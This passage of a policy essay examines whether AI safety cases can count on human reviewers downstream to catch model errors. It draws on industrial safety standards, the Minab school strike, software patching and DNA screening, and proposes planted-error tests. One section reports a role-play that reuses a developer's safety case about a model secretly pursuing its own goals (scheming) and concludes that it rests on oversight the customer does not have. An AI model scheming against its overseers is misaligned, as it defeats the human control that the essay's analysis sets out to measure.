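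Reports of compliance can also hide failures. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* distinguishes a record that oversight took place from evidence of what it involved. Its example is whether a hospital could establish, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and which version of the model produced it. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so they may be gone if a patient complains in the seventh month.

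Countries where nobody looks for AI failures can appear safer than countries where people do. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights, such as mass surveillance or social scoring. Canada, France and Germany are on the list, but Turkmenistan isn't. The researchers acknowledge that such uses are easier to detect in more open countries. A developer who read the list as a safety ranking could end up releasing its riskiest product in the country with the least scrutiny.

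### When the safety case is the empty form

Safety cases can have the same problem. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a hot air duct.

The Nimrod fleet had a safety case that was meant to find hazards like this one. BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the design, wrote it for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. On paper, the arrangement had an expert author, an informed customer and an outside check.

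The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that none of the three parties to the Nimrod's safety case had done its job. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear when it presented the work as finished. The ministry's team accepted the work, and QinetiQ signed it off without having read the reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over thirty years, so the safety case had become paperwork to confirm that belief.

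AI companies face a similar temptation to treat months of public use without a known disaster as evidence that a model is safe. If their safety case also cites a law on human oversight as evidence that customers check the output, it relies on a second unverified claim. A reviewer could confirm that the law exists, that the contract mentions it and that the customer has signed, without learning whether anybody reads the output.

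The Haddon-Cave review called for keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and for writing them with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. For an AI system, that would mean writing the case with the nurses and caseworkers who are supposed to catch its mistakes, since they know how much time they have to check.

### When the rule comes first

Some defenders of borrowed institutions find this diagnosis too gloomy. In Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), Terence Wood accepts most of it but notes that health and education were improving in most of the poorest countries while their measured quality of governance barely changed. Imitating institutions may therefore let a state work well enough for some progress. Mozambique offers some support for this view, because public money there moved more efficiently after the reforms than ever before, even though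 practice lagged behind the law.

Wood is also sceptical of the alternative that Pritchett and colleagues favour, in which donors agree on a target, leave the method to the government and pay only for independently verified results. Governments that couldn't meet the target would lose money, and they are often the ones that need it most. Wood would rather keep tasks simple and study why some departments work better than others in the same country.

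Gujarat's pollution audits show that an ineffective verification rule can be made to work. Before researchers set out to make the audits more honest, Gujarat already required audits, licensed auditors and had the power to close factories, but these measures hadn't produced honest auditing by themselves. The audits improved when plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors and someone rechecked the readings.

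Several African medicines regulators have also improved quickly. They too had an outside examiner, since WHO assesses an agency before grading it. This makes the grade better evidence than a statute, though it doesn't prove that the assessments caused the improvement.

A rule can also create liability before a regulator is ready to enforce it. In Buenos Aires, a court could enforce the legal limit on facial recognition. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 digital code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in fully automated decisions. Such rights cost a poor state less than inspections do, because the person affected starts the process. They work only if that person knows a machine was involved, can afford to complain, and can reach a court that will rule against the government.

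The remaining defence is that one regulator can rely on another's work, as Zambia did when it approved an HIV drug. This could also work for tests of the model itself. If European authorities forced a developer to make a model refuse dangerous requests, users in Zambia might get the safer model too. But Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules will spread less easily than European privacy law did. A developer can sell the same model everywhere while supplying full risk documents in Europe and far less detailed ones elsewhere. Others reply that following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models involves changing the model, and that maintaining a separate version for each market would cost too much.

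Deploying a model in another country doesn't ensure that the human oversight comes with it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* explains that European rules can still apply to some reviewers abroad through contracts. An African company that supplies credit scores to a European lender may have to accept audits and show how it governs its AI. A fraud-detection tool that an African bank uses only on its own customers may face no such demand, even if the same company built both systems.

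## Can missing verification lead to catastrophe?

An AI company could accept that many clinics and ministries barely check a model's work and still see little reason to change its safety case. Frontier safety cases are about catastrophes, such as an event that kills a thousand people or more. An AI catastrophe would most likely begin inside AI companies or rich governments, where the most capable models do important work with broad access. These organizations have engineers, lawyers and security teams to check what the models do. Where reviewers are scarce, a model's mistakes lead to wrong doses and late payments. Those harms are serious but not catastrophic, so a safety case about catastrophes can leave them for others to address.

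Much research on AI governance assumes something like this. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, observe that the vast majority of work on governing catastrophic AI risk focuses on the United States, China and Europe. They argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could matter more than people think, because they might host the computers used to train a dangerous model, have developers who fine-tune an openly available one, or help write international rules. But this argument is about where people build and govern dangerous AI. A country could matter in all of these ways even if it made no difference whether its clinics catch a model's errors.

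The objection assumes that well-staffed institutions check AI output well and that harm stays where the checking failed, and either assumption could be wrong.

### Harms that stay local and harms that spread

A harm is local when it falls only on the people who depend on the institution that missed the error. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the example of a tool from Epic, a medical software company, meant to warn hospitals about sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This put only those hospitals' patients at risk.

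For other harms, the weakest defender determines how well everyone is protected. Economists often illustrate this with a low-lying island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the landowners who built higher stretches just as badly.

The difference affects how much one bad institution matters. Suppose ten countries each face 100 threats. Nine of them stop 90% and the tenth stops 10%.

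- If the harms are local, 180 of the 1,000 threats get through, half of them in the tenth country. The other nine countries are no worse off because of it.
- If the weakest defender sets the protection, all ten countries are only 10% protected, although the average country stops 82%.

Most of the errors that reviewers miss in clinics, courts and benefits offices are local. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, whom Abungu and colleagues quote, therefore generalize too far when they say that all AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology".

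Local harms can still add up to a very large one. If a model advised on 100 million clinic visits a year, and one visit in 100,000 ended in a death that better checking would have prevented, 1,000 people would die each year. A safety case that covers only single catastrophic events would leave these deaths out. This is a good reason for safety cases to cover ordinary harm too, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about catastrophes.

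### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other accounts, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026), put the number of children at 123. Several news organisations have cited US officials confirming US involvement.

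The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. With its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each, since many people can work at once and planners had chosen some targets long before. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

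Reports differ on how much AI had to do with the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound would have been on a target list that analysts had built up over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. In this account, analysts missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images, such as new walls and a separate entrance. An AI system that searched the internet might have prevented the strike.

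Later reports describe a larger role for AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline mentions only the AI system, which is one of the three factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

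The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. It began an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them as of O'Connor's 26 November article.

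The accounts agree much more about the checking than about the software. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019, seven years before the strike, and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry.

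There were other chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Albergotti's account, reviewers would also have rechecked each target in the last day or two before a strike, but a reviewer with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that this was a military site. Staff cuts probably made the error harder to catch. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the military's programme for reducing civilian harm was gone. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one, although the military refilled a handful of the posts for the war.

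This state has some of the best satellite images in the world and lawyers who examine its target lists, so the strike is good evidence against assuming that a rich government will catch errors because it has the staff and equipment to do so. The strike doesn't show how often such checks fail, because nobody outside the military knows how many wrong targets reviewers removed from the list. People also made terrible mistakes before they had AI. In 1988, a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, an error that investigators blamed on overwhelmed crew members.

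Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. That check comes too late for the people in the building, but without it the military can't tell whether its tools are making errors more or less common. It will then enter the next campaign with the same detection rate.

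The reports also conflict about what Anthropic's Claude does within Maven. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If The Decoder is right, Anthropic's claim that no major government relies heavily on a Claude model looks doubtful.

The deaths at Minab, terrible as they were, happened at one site, so they fall outside the catastrophes that frontier safety cases cover. A similar mistake could lead to such a catastrophe if it provoked a nuclear-armed state, or if an AI system mistook a false alarm for an attack and leaders had only minutes to decide. Both scenarios are conjecture, and they would depend on a few heavily armed governments, not on the world's weakest reviewers. The objection is probably right about where this danger lies, but it relies too much on those governments checking well.

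### Repairing software as fast as AI finds the flaws

AI is making it much quicker to find flaws in software. The software's maker then has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A developer that releases a model with strong hacking skills may be assuming that these fixes will be installed before attackers use the same skills. This assumption is similar to relying on downstream verification, though nobody is reading the model's output.

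A hospital's technical team can fall behind on software patches, just as reviewers fall behind when they have too much to read. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team can test and install 40 patches a month and 50 come out. After a year, it will be 120 behind. If AI doubles the number of patches to 100 a month, the team will be 720 behind. If AI also doubles the team's speed, it will be 240 behind, which is still twice the original backlog. The backlog overstates the danger, because a sensible team would install the most important patches first.

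Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are fairly optimistic about this risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone can download these tools for free. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

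The comparison has limits. A fuzzer finds flaws but doesn't plan and carry out attacks, whereas Anthropic's model hacked real websites during testing. Deeper access also mainly helps the companies that write software, and a patch doesn't protect a school that uses the software until someone installs it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* similarly says that large companies can spend heavily on security, while organisations with fewer resources will find it much harder to use AI for defence. The foundation controls OpenAI, whose models are part of the reason these organisations need better defences. Kapoor and Narayanan's list is a plausible guess at who is most exposed, but it doesn't show how exposed they are, because they give no figures for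 how long such organisations take to install a patch.

Most of this harm is local. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread around the world through computers whose owners hadn't installed a patch Microsoft released two months earlier, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. But the worm generally couldn't infect a patched computer, even if the one next to it was unpatched. An organisation that keeps up with its patches therefore gets much of the benefit itself, unlike the owner of a high stretch of sea wall, who can still be flooded by water coming over a neighbour's lower stretch.

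A hospital that patches its own systems perfectly is still vulnerable, because it needs electricity and water. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recall in *Load-Bearing* that American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to replace some of the people who run these systems, which would leave fewer opportunities to step in or reverse a mistake. If one flaw affected many utilities at once, local failures could add up to a national emergency. There is good evidence that organisations leave known flaws unrepaired and that people suffer as a result, but it is still a forecast that AI will turn this into a catastrophe.

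### Screening DNA orders and spotting outbreaks

If an AI company's filters against biological misuse fail, the remaining safeguards are run by people outside the company who may not know about the model. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker with the necessary information would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill to carry out a biological attack. Safeguards at those later steps work whether or not the attacker used AI.

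One such safeguard is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check whether an order resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps.

Screening orders depends much more on the weakest participant than patching does, because a careful supplier can't make up for a careless one. Strict rules also give a country limited protection if its neighbours have none, since a contagious disease can cross borders. Kapoor and Narayanan don't estimate what share of orders suppliers screen now, so we can't tell from their argument how lax the least careful suppliers are.

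Disease surveillance comes later. A clinic notices an unusual illness, a laboratory identifies it, and a health ministry warns everybody else. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a country that notices an outbreak 20 days late has 16 times as many cases to deal with, and some of the infected people will have travelled.

Under the International Health Regulations, nearly every country has agreed to maintain a surveillance system and tell WHO about outbreaks that might cross borders. Countries grade their own systems each year, and outside evaluation is voluntary. A country that only looks prepared can therefore give itself a high grade.

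African countries submit few reports of drug side effects, which is indirect evidence that health reporting is uneven. But those reports concern a different system, and national wealth can also be a poor guide to the quality of health reporting. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa were the first to identify the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, ahead of much richer countries.

AI could make disease surveillance better or worse. Suppose clinics across a region use a model that misclassifies an unfamiliar fever as malaria. Each diagnosis might look reasonable to the nurse who reads it, and the outbreak would become visible only if someone compared the records. No real case supports this yet, but it is probably the clearest way ordinary missed errors could contribute to a global disaster, because the weak checking that harms a single patient would also delay the warning to everyone else.

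| Route | Whose failure matters | What has evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that act on AI output under time pressure | A few powerful states | Checks failed before the Minab strike; AI's part in it is disputed | That such a mistake sets off a much larger war |
| Repairing software flaws | Mostly each organisation for itself; utilities and shared suppliers for many others | Known flaws stay unrepaired, and attacks on them disrupt hospitals | That AI makes attacks outrun repairs badly enough for a catastrophe |
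| DNA screening and disease surveillance | The weakest supplier or country, for everybody | Outbreaks cross borders, and late detection makes them worse | That AI helps someone cause one, or that unchecked AI hides one |

The objection therefore holds for most of the settings where verification capacity is lowest, since a newsroom or benefits office that misses errors is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The objection fails most clearly for biological safeguards, where a poor country's laboratories can affect how well a rich country is protected.

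### Should institutions or developers carry the burden?

If whether some catastrophes happen depends on defenders outside AI companies, one response is to strengthen those defenders. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" among defences against AI risk and want it to become central. In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

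Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think making models safe, or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands, can be only part of the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If society relies on a single barrier for all its protection, a cheaper way to train models could remove it.

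The idea dates back to at least 2024, when *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argued that most approaches to AI risk focus on changing what AI systems can do and who can use them, and that society also has to adapt. Resilience may be getting less neglected. According to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But that commitment doesn't mean hospitals have patched their systems yet, and Kapoor and colleagues made their claim more than a month after the article appeared.

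Resilience requires a lot from institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate agencies, build early warning systems and quickly send information to the people who need it. Schools and hospitals would have to test their own defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such tasks, and they blame decades of accumulated procedures and chances to block decisions. If the United States struggles with these tasks, countries with far weaker institutions will struggle more.

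Others would rather put the burden on developers. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan are replying, thinks AI may justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Some critics of the industry want to slow down the development of more capable models, and Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI companies have recently called for a slowdown too. The practical case for focusing on developers is strong, because they create the risk and a government can supervise a handful of companies much more easily than it can improve thousands of hospitals.

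Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such limits would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. A government might begin by testing models before release and end up licensing them, banning open models and controlling what researchers may publish. This could happen, but it isn't inevitable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some modest measures, and they think testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

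The larger problem with relying on resilience is timing. If dangerous capabilities spread within months and weak institutions take decades to improve, the places that most need resilience will get it too late. Delaying the spread by a few months wouldn't solve this, because a competent health ministry takes far longer to build.

But some kinds of resilience need only a few capable organisations, even where local institutions are weak. A software company can install patches automatically on computers in every country, and a fairly small number of DNA suppliers could screen orders for the whole world. Disease surveillance is harder because it needs nurses and laboratories nearly everywhere, and people who can recognise when something looks odd.

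RAND, a research organisation, argues that a country's gains from AI will depend on how much remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption, which gives each government a selfish reason to pay for its own defences. That reason is strong for patching, where a country keeps most of the benefit, but weaker for surveillance, where much of the benefit goes to people abroad. Rich countries therefore have a good reason to help pay for laboratories in poorer ones, even if they care only about their own citizens.

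## How could a safety case account for verification capacity?

Like AI developers, makers of industrial components may never see their customers' sites. Several industries deal with this by writing down which parts of the safety argument are the seller's responsibility and which are the buyer's.

### What the seller states and what the buyer must show

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when a tank gets too full. A company that claims its component meets the standard must supply a safety manual with it. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the maker of a component, such as a level sensor, knows how often it fails, given certain assumptions about its use. The maker usually doesn't know the rest of the system, the conditions the sensor will work in, or whether the site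 has the people and equipment to inspect and test it. The engineer who builds the whole system knows these things but not how the sensor works inside.

Many sensors also come with a certificate, which the standard doesn't require. The association warns that the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case, and that a sensor with a certificate but no manual doesn't comply. The safety rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so an excellent sensor can't make up for a valve that sticks.

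Carmakers do something similar under ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. A supplier can develop a part as a "safety element out of context", before anyone has decided which car it will go into. The electric motor that McDermid and colleagues found hard to analyse was developed this way. The supplier writes down its assumptions of use, and the carmaker has to check that they hold in the actual car. If they don't, either the part or the car has to change.

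Railways call these assumptions safety-related application conditions. Under the European Union Agency for Railways' *Clarification Note on Safe Integration* (2020), a railway that receives such conditions from a supplier can comply with them or control the risk in another acceptable way. Everyone affected has to agree on who will meet each safety requirement, and nobody may give a requirement to an organisation that has no control over it.

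The agency adds that collecting the suppliers' conditions is not enough, because some risks appear only when the whole railway is running. It gives the example of a regional authority that buys trains without consulting the company that will run them. If the operator takes part from the start, the manufacturer can design out some risks that the operator's staff might otherwise have to work around for years. A ministry that buys an AI model without consulting its caseworkers could easily make the same mistake.

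Failing to tell a buyer about a condition for using a product safely can be disastrous. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. The tank had an independent switch that should have stopped the filling, but the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. According to *Buncefield*, the official report by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, the supplier didn't explain this to the installer or the site. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off.

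The regulators blamed the supplier for not explaining the padlock or asking what the switch was for, and the installer for not finding out. A rule that a professional must review AI output is a little like that padlock, because a customer who doesn't know that the safety argument depends on the rule may take it for legal boilerplate.

### Component safety cases for AI models

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call for AI developers to supply component safety cases. Each covers one part of a system, here the model, and customers can build on it when they write a safety case for the whole system.

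They reached this view after a role-playing exercise about an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the company's safety experts and decision-maker. They tried to reuse a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

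The published case did not transfer because it covered only use inside Google, where the developer could count on its own oversight. Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They therefore argue that what Google DeepMind presented as an inability argument was really a control argument.

The limit on harm was also far too high for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues define "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. The case also had unanswered defeaters.

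The team then tried to build its own argument. It first assumed that oversight designed for human programmers would work as well for an AI agent, but withdrew that assumption because AI works much faster and produces far more code. It never resolved the worry that an agent could do harm before anyone had time to respond. In the end, the team stopped trying to justify deployment and asked only whether RobotCorp should invest in more safeguards and evidence.

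A role-play about an invented company can't show how a real one would fare. One of the researchers had also led an earlier review of Google DeepMind's case, so they already knew its weak points. But anyone can see the mismatch between the two companies' oversight from what the published case covers, without relying on the role-play.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply three things with a model:

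- Safety application conditions, which set out how customers must use the model for the safety claim to hold.
- An analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, including how reliable it is.
- Results of capability tests in a form that customers can use in their own safety cases, tied to an exact version of the model.

The first of these is the natural place to state any downstream verification the argument needs. In their usage policies, AI companies already tell some customers to review outputs, but they don't specify how well customers must do this.

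### When a human check earns credit

A developer also needs a rule for how much such a check should count. Chemical plants and oil depots use layer of protection analysis, in which engineers estimate how often something will start to go wrong, multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. For example, if a tank starts to overfill once every ten years and an operator misses one overfilling in ten, the tank will overflow about once a century.

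*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the rules for counting a safeguard. Chambers was a specialist at the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A safeguard must be independent of the other safeguards and of whatever started the problem, and it must be able to prevent the accident on its own. The company also needs documents that prove both.

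Human operators often fail the test of independence. HSE would give no credit to an operator who relied on the same sensor as the control system or whose other work competed for their time. By that standard, a caseworker isn't an independent check if they see only the AI's summary of a file or also have to answer the phone all day.

An effective operator must "detect – think – do". Chambers notes that companies often claim credit for detecting a hazard without considering whether the operator could then act. An AI safety case would have the same flaw if it measured how many errors reviewers noticed but not how many they stopped.

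Engineers also limit how much credit they give. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, a plant's ordinary control system includes its operators' actions, and it can count as reducing risk by less than a factor of ten. The equivalent figure for people who check AI outputs is

risk reduction = 1 ÷ (1 − coverage × detection × correction).

The safety case in the earlier example assumed that people stop 95% of errors, which would reduce risk by a factor of 20, twice the limit for the control system. The reviewers in setting A, the well-staffed hospital group, reduce it by a factor of about 2.7, and those in setting B, the small ministry, by a factor of 1.06.

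These figures need supporting evidence. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, supports counting people as safeguards but says companies must validate how often those people succeed, including by testing them. However, *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* observes that engineers usually establish during the analysis whether a safeguard is independent and effective, but often don't think about how to audit it until someone has to do the audit.

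Human error is also hard to measure. *LOPA* (2011) calls it "troublesome" both to estimate its likelihood and to measure its actual rate at a site. Chambers saw companies do the whole analysis at a desk without learning how operators worked, or borrow error rates from sources that had little to do with their plant. A developer that applied a detection rate from a study of intensive care doctors to benefits officers would be borrowing in the same way.

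### A procedure for AI developers

An AI developer could adapt these rules in five steps:

1. Name the people who will do the checking, by role and organisation. "Benefits officers in the ministry's regional offices" will do, but "a qualified professional" won't.
2. State the coverage, detection and correction rates that the safety case assumes, the kinds of error they apply to, and the largest number of outputs they cover.
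3. Ask for evidence from those people doing that work. Records of what they opened and for how long give a rough upper limit on coverage, planted errors measure detection, and the outcome of each objection measures correction.
4. Give no credit without this evidence. The developer should then set the share of errors stopped at zero and judge the model by its full error rate.
5. Decide in advance what would withdraw the claim, who makes that decision and how quickly they must act.

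The fourth step gives developers and customers a reason to collect evidence where it matters most. In setting A, refusing credit for downstream checking raises the expected number of uncaught errors from about 737 to 2,000 a month, so the hospital group has good reason to prove that its reviewers catch errors. In setting B, the number rises only from 1,880 to 2,000, so measuring the ministry's checking precisely would be a poor use of money unless someone planned to improve it.

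Airports already test their baggage screeners with planted errors. Software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. The airport knows how many fake weapons the software added, so it can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many real ones passengers carry.

An outside tester could do the same with AI outputs by slipping false recommendations into a caseworker's ordinary queue. The tester would have to remove any the caseworker missed before they affected a real person. The planted errors should resemble those the current model makes, including omitted facts. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, caseworkers may be more alert than usual during the test.

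The claim should not apply to a new version of the model until someone has repeated the test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organisations often build products on another company's model, which can change without their control or even their knowledge. RobotCorp's claim lasted three months, but if the company moved to a newer model during that time, the coding agent could no longer add code to products until the team had revalidated it.

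For downstream verification, other triggers could include a jump in the number of outputs, the loss of several reviewers, or a poor result on a planted-error test. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose that a deployment should have documented thresholds for withdrawal, a named decision-maker, and a record of how long action takes after a threshold is crossed. These withdrawal arrangements are one of six requirements, and the others are a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named accountable organisation, and a way to appeal. The absence of any one would be enough to block the deployment.

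Triggers only help if someone is monitoring for them. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of documents for US-approved AI medical devices contained a study designed to track the device's performance after release.

Somebody also has to be able to stop the model's use. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models, with penalties for businesses that use an unregistered one. A government could halt use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration, and software might check the register every time a customer used the model. A developer could use a similar check to suspend a single customer whose evidence had expired. This would take far fewer inspectors than visiting every office, but the developer would still have to be willing to suspend a paying customer.

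### Rewriting "a professional reviews outputs"

Suppose the ministry in setting B uses a model to recommend changes to benefit payments. Its contract with the developer says that "a professional reviews outputs". The ministry could satisfy this by having an official open each file for two seconds. A claim that someone could test would look more like this:

> Each month, benefits officers read at least 20% of the model's recommendations before anyone acts on them. They notice at least 50% of the serious errors in those recommendations and stop at least 60% of the noticed errors from changing a payment. This claim covers one named version of the model and up to 100,000 recommendations a month, and it expires after three months.

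The new wording is much less reassuring, because anyone can multiply the three rates and see that officers stop only 6% of serious errors.

To test the claim, an outside team could plant 500 errors at random among the month's recommendations. If the claim is right, officers will read about 100 of them, notice 50 and stop 30. The developer could then say with 95% confidence that officers stop at least about 4% of errors like these, and it should use that figure. If the team planted only 50 errors, officers would probably stop about three, which is too few to estimate the rate with much precision.

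The developer should then look for defeaters. Some likely ones are:

| Reason for doubt | Rate it affects | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers choose the shortest or easiest files | Coverage of the errors that matter | Someone else chooses part of the sample at random |
| The recommendation leaves out a fact about the claimant | Detection | Officers see the original file, and the test includes missing facts |
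| Officers knew when the test was taking place | Detection | Unannounced tests spread over several months |
| Officers use the same model to help them check | Detection | A test on errors the model fails to recognise |
| Managers overrule officers who object | Correction | Records of recent objections and what happened to each |
| Payments change before an officer can reply | Correction | The payment system waits until the officer has decided |

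An unanswered doubt doesn't always invalidate the claim. If officers choose easy files, for instance, the developer could lower the coverage rate or drop the credit altogether, which would make very little difference in this setting.

The developer's safety case allowed 100 uncaught errors a month. The table compares the ministry's options with that limit, and also counts staff mistakes in any work the model doesn't do. It assumes, as before, that without AI the ministry's staff would make 3,000 serious errors in the same 100,000 cases.

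| Option | Model errors that get through | Staff errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy as planned | 1,880 | 0 | 1,880 |
| Wait for a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| Use the model for only 20,000 cases and read every recommendation | 280 | 2,400 | 2,680 |
| Pay for enough officers to read everything | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Do that, and match setting A's detection and correction rates | 670 | 0 | 670 |
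| Don't deploy | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Not using the model is the only option that brings its errors down to 100 or fewer, but it leaves the public with the most errors overall. Narrower use also looks good in a safety case that counts only the model's errors, but it sends 80,000 cases back to staff who make more mistakes than the model does. It would make more sense for the ministry to keep the model away from decisions where its mistakes do the most harm, such as stopping a payment, or where staff are better than the model.

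Extra reviewers are expensive. If an officer needs ten minutes to read a recommendation properly, reading the other 80,000 would take about 90 more full-time officers. That would cut uncaught errors from 1,880 to 1,400. If managers also let officers' objections stand, so that correction rose from 60% to 95%, the number would fall to 1,050 with the same 90 hires.

A better model would help most. But to meet the limit, the ministry would need a model that is wrong no more than about 0.3% of the time, even if it had enough officers to read everything and they caught and corrected errors at the same rates as in setting A. That figure is optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

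On these invented figures, the ministry can justify using the present model while it waits for a better one, provided the model's errors are no more harmful than those staff would have made. But the figures don't support a claim by the developer that officers will stop 95% of the model's errors.

### Can anything replace local reviewers?

A country that can't assess AI models itself could rely on another country's regulator. Railway signalling offers a useful precedent. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of the current European standard for signalling electronics, says countries should be able to accept each other's safety approvals for generic products and generic types of use. This doesn't extend to particular installations, so a country that accepts a foreign approval of a signalling system may still have to show that the system is safe on its own line.

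The same division would suit AI. Zambia could accept a European regulator's findings about a medical model, but would have to assess for itself how well Zambian clinicians check the model's advice.

Paid third-party auditors could measure local checking, for example with planted-error tests. Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which private companies would develop and supply services for regulating AI. Such markets might give a small ministry access to skills it could never hire. But auditors would only measure how well people check, so the ministry would still need someone to do the daily checking.

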